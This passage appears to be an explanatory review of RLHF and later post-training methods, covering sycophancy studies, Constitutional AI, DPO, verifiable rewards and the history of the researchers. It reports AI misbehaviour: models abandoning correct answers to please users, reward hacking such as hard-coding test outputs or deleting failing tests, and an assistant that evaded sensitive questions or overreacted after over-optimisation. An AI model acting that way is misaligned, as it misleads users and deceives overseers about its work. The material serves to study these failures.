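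That pattern did not hold for every company's models. A 2023 forum post, *OpenAI base models are not sycophantic at any size*, reports that two OpenAI base models agreed with the user only 53% to 57% of the time, where 50% would be neutral.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument or poem more when the user claimed to like it. When a user objected to a correct answer, Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hinted at a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, even if the user added "I'm really not sure".

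Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 of Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons to find out whether human judgements encourage this. They used GPT-4 to compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose, although no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers when everything else was equal.

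Sharma and colleagues then collected 266 common misconceptions and compared convincing answers that agreed with them to answers that corrected them. The reward model used for Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

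Five crowdworkers without internet access also judged each pair of answers, one agreeing with a misconception and the other correcting it with an explanation. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They chose the agreeing answer in a share of cases that the researchers called "non-negligible". This was a severe test, because the researchers had used a reward model to pick each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts. The result shows that a well-written falsehood can persuade people, but not how often this happens in ordinary rating.

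Some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began.

### Which stage of training is responsible

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, traced sycophancy through three open models with 3 to 8 billion weights, whose developers had released a version from each stage of training. They used three tests, which measure how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user argues against it, how often it shares the user's stated opinion, and how often it protects the user's self-image when giving personal advice. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic answers.

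| Test | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Abandons answer | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Abandons answer | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Shares opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Shares opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
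| Shares opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Protects self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Protects self-image | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Protects self-image | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. The largest later increase was in how often OLMo 3 shared the user's opinion, and it came from a final stage that used automatic checks of the answers as rewards.

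These results count against the common view that human preferences are the main source of sycophancy, but they don't rule out RLHF as a cause. The three models learned from comparisons by newer methods that use no separate reward model, and none was trained on users' votes. Other models had written many of the examples for supervised fine-tuning. Those models had been through preference training, so raters' tastes may have influenced the three models through those examples.

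Yao and colleagues argue that earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured two different behaviours. They tested 13 versions of open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion weights, on multiple-choice questions. For each question, they measured how far the correct answer led a wrong one in log-probability, and how much this lead shrank when someone in the prompt favoured the wrong answer. If the lead shrinks by 2, the model keeps its answer when the lead was 3 but changes it when the lead was only 1.

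Every base model already gave weight to claims in the prompt, and gave more to a professor's claims than to those of a stranger known to be unreliable. Later training mostly kept this ranking and made the models much firmer in their answers. The second behaviour appeared when the user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" without giving a reason. Base models mostly kept their answers, but every model with further training changed its answer more often than its base model. In one model family this tendency was strongest after supervised fine-tuning and preference training reduced it, while in another it grew at every stage.

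Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that base models often abandoned correct answers. Their simulated users gave reasons and citations when they objected, so the base models may have been responding to those claims rather than to the disagreement itself. On present evidence, RLHF can strengthen sycophancy but is not its only source, and supervised fine-tuning often matters as much.

### Users' votes and raters' choices

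Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared three collections of human judgements. They used a language model to grade how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Its grades matched human labels about 92% of the time. The table shows how often people chose the more agreeable answer minus how often they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

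| Who judged the answers | All claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers hired by Anthropic | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Users of the public site Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Annotators in five countries, for a study of diverse values | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Hired raters can also favour agreement, and Anthropic's crowdworkers did so slightly more than users overall. Much of that agreement was appropriate because the user was right. The groups differed more where agreement does harm. When a lot was at stake for the user, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points among Chatbot Arena users and fell from 12.5 to 2.9 among the crowdworkers. But the groups judged different conversations and answers from different models, so the figures don't isolate the effect of who was judging.

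Shapira and colleagues suggest that users who rate answers to their own questions might be worse judges in such cases because they may believe the mistake in the question and so prefer the answer that repeats it. An independent rater is less likely to share that belief. They present this as a conjecture and have not tested it.

A thumbs-up also has other drawbacks as a reward. The user judges one answer with nothing to compare it to, usually before knowing whether the advice was any good. A developer can tell hired raters to check the facts or penalise flattery, and can dismiss careless ones, but can't do this with users. Users do know things that raters don't, such as what they meant to ask and whether the answer solved their problem. OpenAI still considers their votes useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. User feedback also helped expose the faulty update within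 two days of its release. The case supports using user feedback to find problems, and keeping a separate standard for judging whether praise or agreement was deserved.

### Effects on users and attempts at a remedy

According to the studies that Yang and colleagues cite, sycophantic models make people less inclined to act considerately towards others and more dependent on the model. They can also mislead beginners who are solving problems, and leave people with more extreme views that they hold too confidently.

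After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good, give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, and offer more ways to personalise ChatGPT. Some forms of personalisation can increase sycophancy. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement, placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

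Other remedies change the reward. Sharma and colleagues made a reward model's choices less sycophantic by adding a request for truthful answers to the conversation it scored. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false claim. The penalty would be just large enough to keep training from increasing agreement, or 0.20 in the example with a score difference of 0.20. They derived this correction mathematically but did not test it in training. It also depends on a program that can recognise agreement, and a policy could learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

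Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than one trained with instructions that played these values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

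Yang and colleagues recommend starting earlier, with the examples used for supervised fine-tuning. Their three models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many of these as preference examples, and the individual datasets most strongly associated with sycophancy were all used for supervised fine-tuning.

Yao and colleagues warn against judging any remedy only by how rarely a model changes its answer, because a model that never changes its answer also keeps its wrong ones. They want a model to keep a high-confidence answer when the user merely objects, to give more weight to a credible source than to a discredited one, and to change its answer more readily when its confidence is lower. Some of the models they tested met at least one of these conditions, but none met all three.

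## Later methods that replace parts of the recipe

InstructGPT's training used human comparisons, a reward model fitted to them, and PPO. Since 2022, researchers have found substitutes for each part. A language model can compare the answers, a different loss can remove the need for a separate reward model, and a program can check answers that are clearly right or wrong.

### Critiques and revisions from written principles

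*Constitutional AI* describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without human judgements of harm. The company's previous assistant had learned to evade sensitive questions, and changing its intended behaviour required collecting new comparisons. The researchers instead wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution. One principle is to prefer the answer that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

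In the first stage, a model corrects its own answers:

1. A model trained only to be helpful receives a prompt designed to provoke harm. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
2. A program draws a principle at random and instructs the model to criticise its answer. The model writes that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
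3. The program instructs the model to rewrite the answer. The new version advises against the plan and warns of legal trouble.
4. The program repeats the critique and revision until it has four revisions, drawing a new principle each time.
5. A base model trains on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers so that it remains useful.

The first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content. The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and for large models, skipping them made no noticeable difference to how harmless the revisions were. The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

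The second stage is RLHF, except that a language model replaces people in comparing answers for harmlessness. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each prompt. Another language model then receives the conversation, one principle and the two answers, labelled A and B, and its probabilities for "A" and "B" become the training label. If it gives A 70%, the reward model learns to predict a 70% preference for A. This produced 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness, which the researchers combined with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness.

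The judge was more accurate when it reasoned in writing before choosing, but its probabilities were then close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on them gave more extreme answers. The researchers therefore limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% preference corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, while a 99% preference corresponds to 4.6. The limit keeps the reward model from learning very large score differences from overconfident probabilities.

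Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm, at the same level of helpfulness. The new assistant almost never evaded a question and usually explained its objections. However, the evaluation favoured the new method, because the researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer an explanation to an evasion when both were equally harmless. The raters whose choices trained the older assistant had not been told this. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a better description of the goal rather than from the AI judge.

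The policy could also over-optimise this reward. After too much training, it responded too harshly to harmful prompts or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help and required no new human labels.

People still played a large part in the training. They supplied all the helpfulness comparisons, and the model that wrote the first answers had been trained on human feedback. The researchers chose the principles themselves, in a way they called fairly ad hoc, and thought a wider group should revise them.

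### AI and human judgements on the same tasks

Because *Constitutional AI* used human judgements for helpfulness and AI judgements for harm, it doesn't show how the two kinds of judgement compare on the same task. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google made that comparison in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), using OpenAI's Reddit summaries and Anthropic's conversations. They fitted one reward model to the original human choices and another to the choices of the Google language model PaLM 2, then trained a policy with each. Human evaluators judged the policies' answers.

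| Measure | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the supervised model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the supervised model's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies judged harmless | 76% | 88% |

The small differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant, and evaluators who compared the two policies directly had no clear preference. The supervised model's replies were harmless 64% of the time. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

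Human judgements still helped to set up the AI judge. For each task, the researchers tried several sets of instructions for PaLM 2 and kept the one that agreed best with 3,000 to 4,000 existing human choices. For summaries, they used only comparisons in which the rater was very confident. The experiment therefore shows that AI can supply most of the labels when people have already labelled enough examples to test it.

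Language models, especially small ones, can also favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 judge each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the results. This cancels a preference for the first answer, but not a preference for a certain length or tone. Careless human raters make different mistakes, which partly cancel out over many comparisons, but a single AI judge can repeat the same mistake in every label, and collecting more labels from it doesn't correct that mistake.

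When the AI judge was only as large as the policy, evaluators still preferred the resulting summaries to the supervised model's 68% of the time. This rose to 74% when Lee and colleagues dropped the reward model and had the small judge score each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. Unlike a reward model fitted to early answers, this judge doesn't become outdated as the policy changes. But it has to run throughout training, so they chose a small one to save computation.

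Combining human and AI labels did not improve on human labels alone in their experiments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes newer work that combines a small set of good human judgements with many cheap but biased AI labels.

### Specifications and rubrics

Developers now write much longer documents than the 16 principles of 2022. A *model specification* sets out how a model should behave and which considerations come first when they conflict. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and rewarded GPT-4o during training partly for following its principles. Written guidelines can also define the labels for a reward model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a safety reward model trained on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe according to such guidelines.

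A specification covers every request, so the judge has to work out how it applies to each one. A *rubric* is a list of criteria for grading the answers to a single prompt. For a letter asking a landlord to repair the heating, a rubric might give 2 points for stating when the heating failed and 1 point for requesting a repair date, and deduct 2 points for an invented legal threat. A language model checks each item, and the total becomes the reward, so a warm, well-written letter that contains none of these items scores 0.

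Rubrics divide a vague judgement into narrow questions, much as Sparrow's rules did for harmful replies. Lambert classes them as a form of AI feedback, and they share its weaknesses. The grader can make mistakes, and a policy can learn to satisfy the grader by mentioning each item without improving the letter. The letter also earns no credit for qualities the rubric's author didn't think of.

### Training on comparisons without a separate reward model

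AI feedback makes labels cheaper but doesn't simplify the rest of training. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his textbook, that PPO uses four networks: the policy, a frozen reference model, the reward model, and a *value model* that estimates how much reward to expect from each point in an answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to train on comparisons with only the policy and the reference model. Their method, DPO, also doesn't need the policy to generate new answers during training.

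The derivation starts from the usual goal of RLHF, a high reward with a KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\,|\,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\,|\,x)}\right]$$

Now define a policy $\pi^*$ that multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by a number $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi^*(y\,|\,x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\,|\,x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \qquad\qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\,|\,x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

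Taking the logarithm gives $r(x,y)$ in terms of $\pi^*$, and substituting this into the goal turns it into

$$\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy being trained. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is 0 only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. Their rewards are 0.1 and 0, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Multiplying each probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ gives 1.36 and 0.5, so $Z$ is 1.86 and the best policy gives the answers probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. For a real language model, $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could write, which is far too many to add up.

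Rafailov and colleagues avoided this by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\,|\,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\,|\,x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy $\pi$ that is being trained gives the DPO loss for a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$:

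$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}} \qquad\qquad m = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\,|\,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\,|\,x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\,|\,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\,|\,x)}$$

This is the standard loss for a reward model, with $\beta$ times the log ratio as the score. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log ratios are 0, the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose after some training with $\beta = 0.1$, the log ratios are +2 for the chosen answer and −1 for the rejected one. The policy is then 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write the chosen answer and 0.37 times as likely to write the rejected one. The margin $m$ is 0.1 × (2 + 1), or 0.3, which gives a predicted preference of 57% and a loss of 0.55.

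Training continues to widen the margin, but more slowly as the prediction improves. A predicted preference of 90% requires the log ratios to differ by 22 with $\beta = 0.1$, but only by 4.4 with $\beta = 0.5$. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

### What the loss leaves open

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. Log ratios of −1 and −4 give the same loss as +2 and −1, although in the first case both answers have become less likely. The lost probability goes to other answers, possibly ones that nobody has judged.

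*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example with three possible answers. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never writes the third. The training data contain one comparison, in which the first answer is preferred to the second. A policy that writes the first answer 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time minimises the DPO loss, because it never writes the second. The best policy under a KL penalty cannot write the third, because the reference model never does.

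Language models hardly ever give an answer a probability of exactly 0, so the example overstates the danger. But Xu and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem in an experiment with eight prompts and eight possible answers. DPO raised the probability of an answer that didn't appear in the comparisons from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also gave inaccurate scores to some unseen answers, but PPO limited the effect of these errors because it samples new answers and applies the KL penalty to them.

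### Comparisons with PPO

In the tests by Rafailov and colleagues, GPT-4 picked DPO's summaries of Reddit posts over the posters' own 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. People who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summary 58% of the time. DPO also did better on news articles, which neither policy had trained on. It achieved these results with little tuning, but the largest model tested had only 6 billion weights. GPT-4 also tended to pick longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so the researchers prompted it to consider conciseness.

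Later tests were more favourable to PPO. Xu and colleagues trained models with 7 billion weights on Anthropic's comparisons and had GPT-4 judge the replies. PPO's replies won 42% of the time, DPO's won 30% and the rest were ties. The difference was much larger on difficult programming problems, for which they used a model with 34 billion weights. The model could write 1,000 programs for each problem and submit 10 of them. After PPO, it solved 22.4% of the problems, compared with 15.2% after supervised fine-tuning alone. After DPO, it solved none and often produced meaningless code.

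PPO needed careful tuning to get these results. On the introductory problems of another programming test, Xu and colleagues' first version of PPO lowered the success rate from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages, using larger batches and gradually updating the reference model raised it to 44.4%. A comparison between PPO and DPO can therefore depend heavily on how much work went into tuning PPO.

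The gaps were smaller in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), which used the same base models and comparisons for both methods. On average, PPO scored 1.3 points higher in reasoning, 2.9 in coding and 2.3 in safety, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness. For many developers, such gains may not justify the extra networks and tuning that PPO requires.

### Training on fresh answers

PPO also differs from the original DPO in that it trains on answers the policy has just generated, rather than on a fixed collection. The Atari experiments had shown that continued feedback helps, but people kept supplying new judgements in those experiments. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, investigated whether fresh answers help even without new human judgements.

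The offline policies learned directly from a fixed set of comparisons. The online policies generated new answers during training, and a model fitted to the same comparisons judged them. Both used the same loss, which is closely related to DPO's. On all four datasets, the online policies generally did better at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and their best results were higher.

This is surprising, because the judging model had learned only from the same comparisons as the offline policies. Tang and colleagues considered whether the online answers were more varied or the recorded ones too poor, but neither explained the gap convincingly. They also found that the offline policies were better at telling which of two answers people would prefer, but wrote worse answers. One likely reason is that an offline policy can learn to rank two recorded answers that it would rarely write,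 which does little to improve the answers it does write. Offline training improved when the recorded answers resembled the starting policy's own.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often the policy supplied new answers. They started from a Llama model with 8 billion weights. A program checked the final answers to mathematics problems, and an existing reward model scored the replies to general requests. The table shows the share of correct answers on a mathematics test and the length-corrected rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's replies to those of a reference model.

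| Training | Mathematics | General requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, new answers from the latest policy every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| DPO, new answers from the latest policy at every step | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| Group scoring (GRPO) | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Most of the improvement over offline DPO came from fresh answers rather than a different algorithm. In mathematics, updating the answer-generating model only once every 100 steps gave 58.9%. Updating it this rarely lets many machines generate answers in parallel without waiting for each training step.

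However, fresh answers don't explain every advantage of PPO. When Xu and colleagues ran repeated rounds of DPO on the difficult programming problems, the model solved only 3.2% of them. This result doesn't directly contradict that of Lanchantin and colleagues, who tested a different model on mathematics and general requests.

### Checking the answer

For some tasks, a program can check whether an answer is right, so nobody has to judge which answer is better. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) called training on such checks *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The policy receives a reward only if its answer passes the check, for example if its final number matches the known solution or its text meets a stated condition.

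They used this as the last of three stages, after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The table shows scores for their largest model, which has 405 billion weights.

| Test | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult mathematics (MATH) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 82.4 | 85.0 | 86.0 |
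| Programming (HumanEval) | 95.7 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |
| Safety | 87.7 | 85.5 | 86.7 |

Preference training raised scores most on general requests, where another model judges which reply is better, but it lowered the score on difficult mathematics. Verifiable rewards then produced their largest gain there, though they did not improve every score either.

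DeepSeek relied on verifiable rewards much more heavily. It trained R1-Zero from a base model without any example answers. A program checked answers to mathematical problems against known solutions and ran submitted code on test cases. The model received a second, equally weighted reward for putting its reasoning between special markers, but the reward did not specify how it should reason.

The training algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), is a simpler relative of PPO. It has no value model to estimate how well the policy usually does. The policy instead answers each question several times, and each answer's advantage is its distance from the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation:

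$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is +3.87, so a rare success has a large effect. If all 16 answers are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs questions that the policy solves sometimes but not always.

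R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. The average human competitor scores far lower. During training, the model's answers became much longer, and it more often checked its work and tried a different approach. These results were impressive in early 2025, but later models have done much better.

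### Rewards for answers that only pass the check

DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because policies had exploited them in large-scale training. Unlike a reward model, a program that checks answers doesn't become less accurate when the policy writes unfamiliar text. DeepSeek could therefore use a KL penalty coefficient of only 0.001 and replace the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

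But the check covers only part of what people want from an answer. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts any list, and the tests contain only the lists [3, 1, 2] and [2, 1]. A program can pass by returning [1, 2, 3] for every list of three numbers and [1, 2] for every list of two. If the policy writes such a program during training, it receives the full reward and becomes more likely to write similar ones. If the policy can also edit the test files, it gets the same reward for deleting a failing test as for fixing the code.

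In the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, rewarding programs for passing two very simple tests barely increased how often they were correct. Using more tests, and preventing the policy from reading or changing them, makes cheating harder than solving the problem, but the risk remains because someone still has to decide what to test.

Mathematical answers are similarly difficult to check. A random guess among four multiple-choice options is right a quarter of the time, and the check would reward a correct guess as much as a full solution. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore removed multiple-choice questions. They also removed problems that asked for a proof, which is hard to check by matching answers, and problems written by language models, whose stated solutions might be wrong. A check can also reject a right answer written in an unexpected form, so they used a program that recognises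 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as equal.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero could reach correct answers through reasoning that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of more readable examples and then added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. The reward slightly reduced the model's task performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer readable reasoning.

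### What people still judge

R1's training also returned to preferences. DeepSeek fitted a reward model for helpfulness to 66,000 pairs of answers that another of its language models had judged. The language model judged each pair four times with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept only pairs with a clear difference. It also made sure that chosen and rejected answers had similar lengths overall. Even so, it used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final reinforcement learning stage, because longer training with them risked over-optimisation.

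Lanchantin and colleagues found that the two kinds of reward can work well together in one model. A model trained on both mathematics and general requests did better on general requests than a model trained only on general requests.

In the September 2026 edition of his textbook, Lambert treats verifiable rewards as an addition to preference training, which is still used to refine style. For example, a user panicking about a presentation may get a brisk list of tasks or a warmer reply that suggests one practice run and some rest. Both can give sound advice, and no program can check which one the user would rather read.

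Lambert writes in another chapter, *Preference Data*, that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown. As of 2026, no open model has come with all of its human preference data and an account of how the developers collected it. Collecting such data can cost hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. The data works best when raters compare answers from the current family of models, so developers cannot simply reuse old data. Many new teams use AI feedback or existing reward models instead. According to Lambert, the other main uses of human work are now writing post-training prompts, which determine what subjects a model practises, and producing data for tasks at the limit of what models can do.

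## The researchers who built the method and the raters who supplied the judgements

A small group of researchers extended RLHF from video games to chat assistants, and in their papers they gave the safety of future AI systems as a reason for the work. Hired contractors made most of the judgements. Both groups influenced what the models learned, because the researchers wrote the labelling instructions and the contractors interpreted them.

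### Who wrote the four main papers

Only Paul Christiano co-wrote all four papers that took the method from Atari games to InstructGPT. The table lists everyone who co-wrote at least two of them.

| Researcher | 2017, games and robots | 2019, GPT-2 | 2020, Reddit summaries | 2022, InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Dario Amodei | yes | yes | yes | |
| Jeff Wu | | yes | yes | yes |
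| Tom Brown | yes | yes | | |
| Jan Leike | yes | | | yes |
| Alec Radford, Nisan Stiennon, Daniel Ziegler | | yes | yes | |
| Ryan Lowe, Long Ouyang | | | yes | yes |

By Christiano's account, in 2017 he first considered using only simulated raters, but Amodei, then his manager at OpenAI, persuaded him to use real people. That summer he and Radford tried the method on an older kind of language model, but the results did not look good enough to pursue. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving started a larger language-model team, which produced the GPT-2 experiments. Irving then left for DeepMind, and Christiano led the team until he left OpenAI at the start of 2021, when Leike took over.

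Leike had come to OpenAI from DeepMind, where he worked on the Atari experiments and on recursive reward modelling. Amodei and Brown left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, and both co-wrote its 2022 paper on a helpful and harmless assistant. Amanda Askell worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI and had also moved to Anthropic by the time the InstructGPT paper appeared. Leike joined Anthropic in 2024. The two companies' early assistants resembled each other partly because some of the same people had developed the method.

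### Safety, sales and changing names

Christiano and colleagues mentioned concerns about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems", and wrote that if people could communicate their real goals to an agent, it would be a significant step towards addressing these concerns. Ziegler and colleagues considered learning rewards for language a key to making reinforcement learning "practical and safe for real-world tasks". Stiennon and colleagues expected the mistakes of more powerful systems to be subtler and more dangerous than an invented fact in a summary, which does little damage and is easy to spot.

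The commercial motive became stronger as the method improved. Christiano recalls that the 2020 work refined the method until it seemed ready for production, and that part of the team then began applying it to OpenAI's products. In the TIME investigation *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023) reports that GPT-3 was hard to sell because it produced violent, sexist and racist remarks. Ouyang and colleagues combined the two motives. They wanted methods that would work for future AI systems, and they valued tests with paying customers because these showed what worked in practice.

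The terminology also changed, from "human preferences" in the titles of the 2017 and 2019 papers to "human feedback" in those of the 2020 and 2022 papers. The 2020 team was called Reflection, and the InstructGPT team was called Alignment. By 2023, some researchers used "RLHF" only for PPO with a reward model, while others used it for any training that rewards what human reviewers like. The broader term now in use, "post-training", refers to a stage of training, whatever its purpose. Calling the training "alignment" implies that it has made a model do what people want, which needs evidence. Christiano has warned against treating progress in RLHF as progress in alignment.

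### Christiano's defence

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano answered other safety researchers who thought the work had done more harm than good. He thought the simplest plausible way to make AI systems do what people want was to have people judge the systems' actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and to reward the actions they rated highly. He expected this to run into trouble because consequences are hard to judge and a capable system might behave well until it had a chance to do serious damage.

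Before 2017, however, most researchers he talked to dismissed the idea because human judgements seemed too expensive. He argued that someone had to make the simple version work before others would take its deeper problems seriously. Building it would also show which predicted failures occur. More ambitious methods such as debate need the same components, especially a reward learned from costly human judgements.

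Christiano thought the harm this work did by speeding up AI progress was small. He believed RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that other developers would have adopted RLHF once it became valuable. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

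### Did RLHF make ChatGPT possible?

One commenter found this hard to believe so soon after ChatGPT's success. They attributed most of that success to RLHF and guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI, partly because it started a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano replied that other things mattered more: ChatGPT was designed for conversation, anyone could easily try it, and the public had not noticed how much language models had improved. He thought a version trained only on good example conversations would have had a very similar effect.

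The commenter estimated total investment in AI at 200 to 500 billion dollars a year, so the extra 10 billion would be 2% to 5% of the total. Christiano accepted this as plausible. He guessed that very advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later without the ChatGPT release, while the commenter guessed 8 to 16 weeks, and neither had data that could settle the question.

Their best evidence was a comparison of two OpenAI models. The company had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that human reviewers rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with PPO and a reward model. Christiano thought the difference between them was real but modest. However, the models' other training data may also have differed, and human ratings had already helped select the examples for text-davinci-002. In the InstructGPT experiments, which offer a cleaner comparison, raters clearly preferred the PPO model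 to the supervised one, but this doesn't show whether the supervised model would have been good enough to sell.

The commenter also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which they considered far less commercially viable and suspected Microsoft had trained without RLHF. Another commenter thought poor supervised training could explain its faults, since it repeated itself much more than other models trained without RLHF. Neither knew how Microsoft had trained it. A better test would give similar users two assistants with the same base model and interface, only one of them trained with RLHF. Researchers could then measure how many people keep using each assistant and how often each gives answers that would embarrass a company.

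Others put the objection as a dilemma. If developers would have adopted RLHF anyway, the early work achieved nothing, and if they would not have, it accelerated AI. Christiano answered that doing something sooner has value in itself and that its drawbacks must be weighed against its benefits.

He also gave a stronger argument against his own position. Debate and splitting tasks into smaller ones needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected, so researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on approaches suited to small models. Later safety methods such as Sparrow's rules and *Constitutional AI* did build on RLHF, since both relied on reward models. But this shows only that the early work was useful. Estimating how much time it saved would require a history of independent efforts at other companies.

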